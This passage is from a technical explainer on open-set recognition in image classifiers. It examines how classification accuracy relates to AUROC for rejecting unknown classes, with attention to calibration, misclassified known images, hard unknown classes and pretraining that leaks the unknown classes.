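### Calibration and its limits

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

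P(label is correct, given confidence p) = p

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 1,000 known images it labels with 80% confidence, about 800 labels are correct. Cross-entropy is a "proper scoring rule", a loss whose average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so a network that minimises it with unlimited training data would be perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that a network with a lower test error is closer to this ideal. Its low confidence would then be a more reliable sign that a label is wrong, and so a better way to detect new classes.

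The argument has a gap, because calibration is defined only on known inputs. Suppose two networks give identical probabilities to every photograph of a dog or a cat, but one labels wolves "dog" with 99% confidence and the other with 55%. The two are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but only the second network's confidence is useful for detecting that wolves are unknown. Training on more photographs of dogs and cats wouldn't determine which network results, because the loss is never computed on wolves.

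Calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence varies between inputs. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives each of them 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate known inputs from unknown ones. The calibration argument also concerns probabilities, while the maximum logit score (MLS) that Vaze and colleagues recommend isn't a probability. Their other explanation, that stronger classifiers give known inputs longer feature vectors, fits the MLS better but also depends on the features of unknown inputs.

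### Misclassified known inputs

Part of the correlation follows from the definition of AUROC. In *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-classified Samples*, Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used TinyImageNet images as unknown inputs. With the MSP, correctly classified known images scored higher than unknown ones 84.7% of the time, while misclassified known images did so only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance.

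The formula for AUROC from the section on feature norms combines the two figures. The network's accuracy was 73.3%, so

AUROC = 0.733 × 84.7% + 0.267 × 50.6% = 75.6%

which matches the measured value. Each known image that the network learns to classify correctly moves, on average, from the group that scores like unknown images to the group that usually scores higher. AUROC therefore rises with accuracy even if the scores within each group don't improve.

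Cen and colleagues also varied the training. The fourth column follows from the other three with the same formula.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct known above unknown | Misclassified known above unknown | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, no augmentation | 59.4% | 81.7% | 50% | 68.6% |
| 100 epochs, augmentation | 68.8% | 84.2% | 51% | 73.7% |
| 300 epochs, augmentation | 73.3% | 84.7% | 51% | 75.6% |

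If accuracy alone had changed between the first row and the last, the AUROC would have reached 73.1%. Fewer mistakes on known images thus account for about 4.5 of the 7 points gained, and better scores account for the rest.

The same calculation for the TinyImageNet recipe divides the gain differently. AUROC rose by 13.4 points between the 100-epoch network with the MLS and the best single network, and accuracy alone explains only about five of them. This breakdown is approximate because the results are averages over five class splits. Most of the gain came from a better ranking of correctly classified images, which scored above unknown ones about 79% of the time before and 88% after. The correlation is therefore partly arithmetic and partly a sign that better training also separates correctly classified images from unknown ones more clearly.

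The overlap between misclassified and unknown inputs depends on the score. Cen and colleagues found that the features of misclassified images were more similar to those of correctly classified images than to those of unknown ones, so they attribute the overlap to how the scores are computed. With ODIN, a score that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, misclassified images scored above unknown ones 64% of the time. On the ImageNet tests P2 and P3, the MLS also ranked misclassified images above unknown ones more often than the MSP did. The overlap also occurs in video. In a test on clips of human actions, misclassified clips scored above unknown ones only 54% of the time with the MSP.

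Cen and colleagues argue that a system should reject its own likely mistakes along with unknown inputs, a task called unified open-set recognition. By that standard, the same network and score had an AUROC of 84.9% instead of 75.6%, and all the methods they tested scored higher. This standard suits a system that passes rejected images to a person, but it is less suitable for one that collects them to discover new classes, because the collection would fill up with difficult examples of known classes.

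### The effect of similar unknown classes

A network's AUROC depends on which unknown classes it is tested on, even though its accuracy on the known classes stays the same. The bird classifier of Vaze and colleagues labelled 86.2% of the known birds correctly. With the MLS, its AUROC was 88.3% on the easy unknown species and 79.3% on the hard ones. Their car classifier was 97.1% accurate, yet Wang and colleagues reported that the AUROC for cars fell from 94.0% on the easy unknown cars to 82.2% on the hard ones.

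Vaze and colleagues also report average precision, which measures how well a score ranks unknown images above known ones when images are sorted from least to most familiar. A random order would score about 25% on each bird test, since about a quarter of the images are unknown. The MLS scored 67.1% on easy birds, 58.2% on medium ones and 47.2% on hard ones. ARPL scored 59.9% on easy birds and 45.3% on hard ones, so the gap between the two methods shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 1.9.

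These losses are much larger than the 0.6-point drop caused by a tenfold increase in the number of unknown ImageNet classes. Which classes are unknown therefore matters more than many of the differences between methods. A good average result on random unknown classes may be a poor guide to how a system will perform when its unknown inputs mostly resemble its known classes.

### Where the correlation weakens

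Vaze and colleagues found the trend less clear when accuracy was very high. This may be because AUROC is then also close to its maximum and has little room to vary, or because accuracy becomes less informative about unknown rejection.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to unknown rejection across different tasks. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* includes a test, P1, in which the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown ones include vehicles and food. The breeds are hard to tell apart but easy to distinguish from the unknown classes. In another test, P3, the known classes are more varied but the unknown ones resemble them. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 was more accurate on P3 (77.7%) than on P1 (67.8%), but its AUROC with the MLS was lower on P3 (83.6%) than on P1 (96.9%).

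Within one task, the evidence fits the findings of Vaze and colleagues better. The networks that van den Bergh and colleagues trained were more accurate than those in the 2024 evaluation, by about six points on P2 and eight on P3. Their AUROC with the MLS was also higher, by about three and four points respectively.

The evaluation also gives reason to doubt AUROC as the measure of success. The MLS had the best AUROC on all three tests, but the ranking changed when the threshold was strict. On P1, with ordinary training and a threshold that let through 0.1% of unknown images, the system accepted and correctly labelled 28% of known images with OpenMax and 14% with the MLS. On P3, no method clearly beat a simple threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP). This supports the view that specialised methods add little when unknown classes are similar to known ones. But it hardly shows that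 a good classifier is enough, because with the MSP and a threshold that let through 10% of unknown images, the system accepted and correctly labelled only 54% of the known ones.

Some kinds of training improve rejection with little or no gain in accuracy. In the experiments by Cen and colleagues, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of the MSP from 75.6% to 84.4%, while accuracy rose only from 73.3% to 73.5%. In the 2024 evaluation, the loss that Dhamija and colleagues proposed for background images raised the AUROC of the MSP on P3 from 80.1% to 83.4%, although accuracy fell by more than a percentage point. Both methods need training images from outside the known classes.

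Outlier exposure did not help the network recognise its own mistakes, and *OpenMix* (2023) reports the same. Outlier exposure seems to teach the network what unfamiliar images look like, but not which familiar images are difficult.

The choice of score can matter as much as accuracy. Cen and colleagues compared at least 15 methods that used neither pretraining nor outlier images. Accuracy ranged only from 71.8% to 76.8%, while AUROC ranged from 74.6% to 83.9%. ODIN had lower accuracy than the MSP network, but its AUROC was six points higher.

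For large models, the relationship may reverse. Wang and colleagues write that the detection of unfamiliar images improves with accuracy on small datasets but gets worse with it on large ones. They give no coefficient, so this is weak evidence by itself. It fits the study by Krumpl and colleagues described earlier, in which advanced training recipes made a ResNet-50 more accurate but worse at OOD detection. Perhaps enlarging a network while keeping the same recipe improves both tasks, while changing the recipe to make a fixed network more accurate can reduce its ability to reject.

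High accuracy also does not ensure that a classifier will reject inputs far from the known classes. A network that Vaze and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 77.7% against photographs from CIFAR-10 but only 73.5% against random noise. People can also defeat any score based on familiarity by altering an unknown input to raise that score.

### Pretraining on the "unknown" classes

Many of the most accurate classifiers are pretrained on a much larger dataset. If that dataset includes the unknown classes, the test no longer measures how the network handles classes it has never seen. Pretraining usually raises accuracy as well, so accuracy and AUROC can correlate because of this earlier exposure to the unknown classes.

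This problem affects the ImageNet results of Vaze and colleagues. Their ViT, which departed from the general trend on both the easy and the hard classes, had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet from which the unknown classes come. MLP-Mixer, another architecture in the comparison, had also been pretrained on it. The results within the ResNet family are safer because those networks were trained only on the 1,000 known classes.

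Cen and colleagues found that starting the ResNet-50 from BiT, a set of publicly available pretrained weights, raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.3% to 86.4% and the AUROC of the MSP from 75.6% to 85.9%. By the formula above, the rise in accuracy alone would have brought the AUROC to about 80%. The remaining six points may come from better general features or from seeing the unknown classes during pretraining. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, because the BiT weights were trained on versions of ImageNet and TinyImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes.

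In the class project *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) compared three pretrained networks, one of them a ViT trained with CLIP. They froze each network, trained only a linear classifier on six CIFAR-10 classes, and used the other four (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) as unknowns. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Pretrained network | MSP | Energy score | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
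|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 65.7 | 70.6 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.0 |

CLIP did far better than the other two networks with every score. When the threshold rejected 95% of unknown images, the system kept up to 62% of the known ones with CLIP, but less than 16% with the others. Bhatti and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the three classifiers, so it's unclear from their results whether CLIP's advantage comes from better classification.

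CLIP has almost certainly seen captioned photographs of frogs, horses, ships and trucks, but that can't fully explain its lead. ImageNet also contains images of these things, and the ResNet-50 pretrained on it did little better than chance with the distance scores. The tiny size of CIFAR images may also have hurt the two convolutional networks more than CLIP. Pretraining wasn't necessary for a good result, since the small network that Vaze and colleagues trained from scratch reached 93.6% on CIFAR-10, although on different class splits.

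Wang and colleagues tested a ViT pretrained with DINO, a method that learns without labels. On the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, it had an AUROC of 81.2% on the easy classes and 76.0% on the hard ones, about one point above their ResNet-50. The same table lists identical results for the ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, which suggests a copying error, so the comparison needs some caution.

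Researchers can avoid the leak by training from scratch or by pretraining on data that excludes the unknown classes, as Vaze and colleagues did with Places. Neither option works for a model like CLIP, because nobody can list every kind of object in hundreds of millions of web images. A fair test would need classes that didn't exist or weren't public when the model was trained.

The leak matters less if a system's unknown inputs will be everyday objects, because a pretrained network will have seen most of them and the benchmark result may be realistic. If the inputs will be new products or newly described diseases, the result is probably too optimistic.
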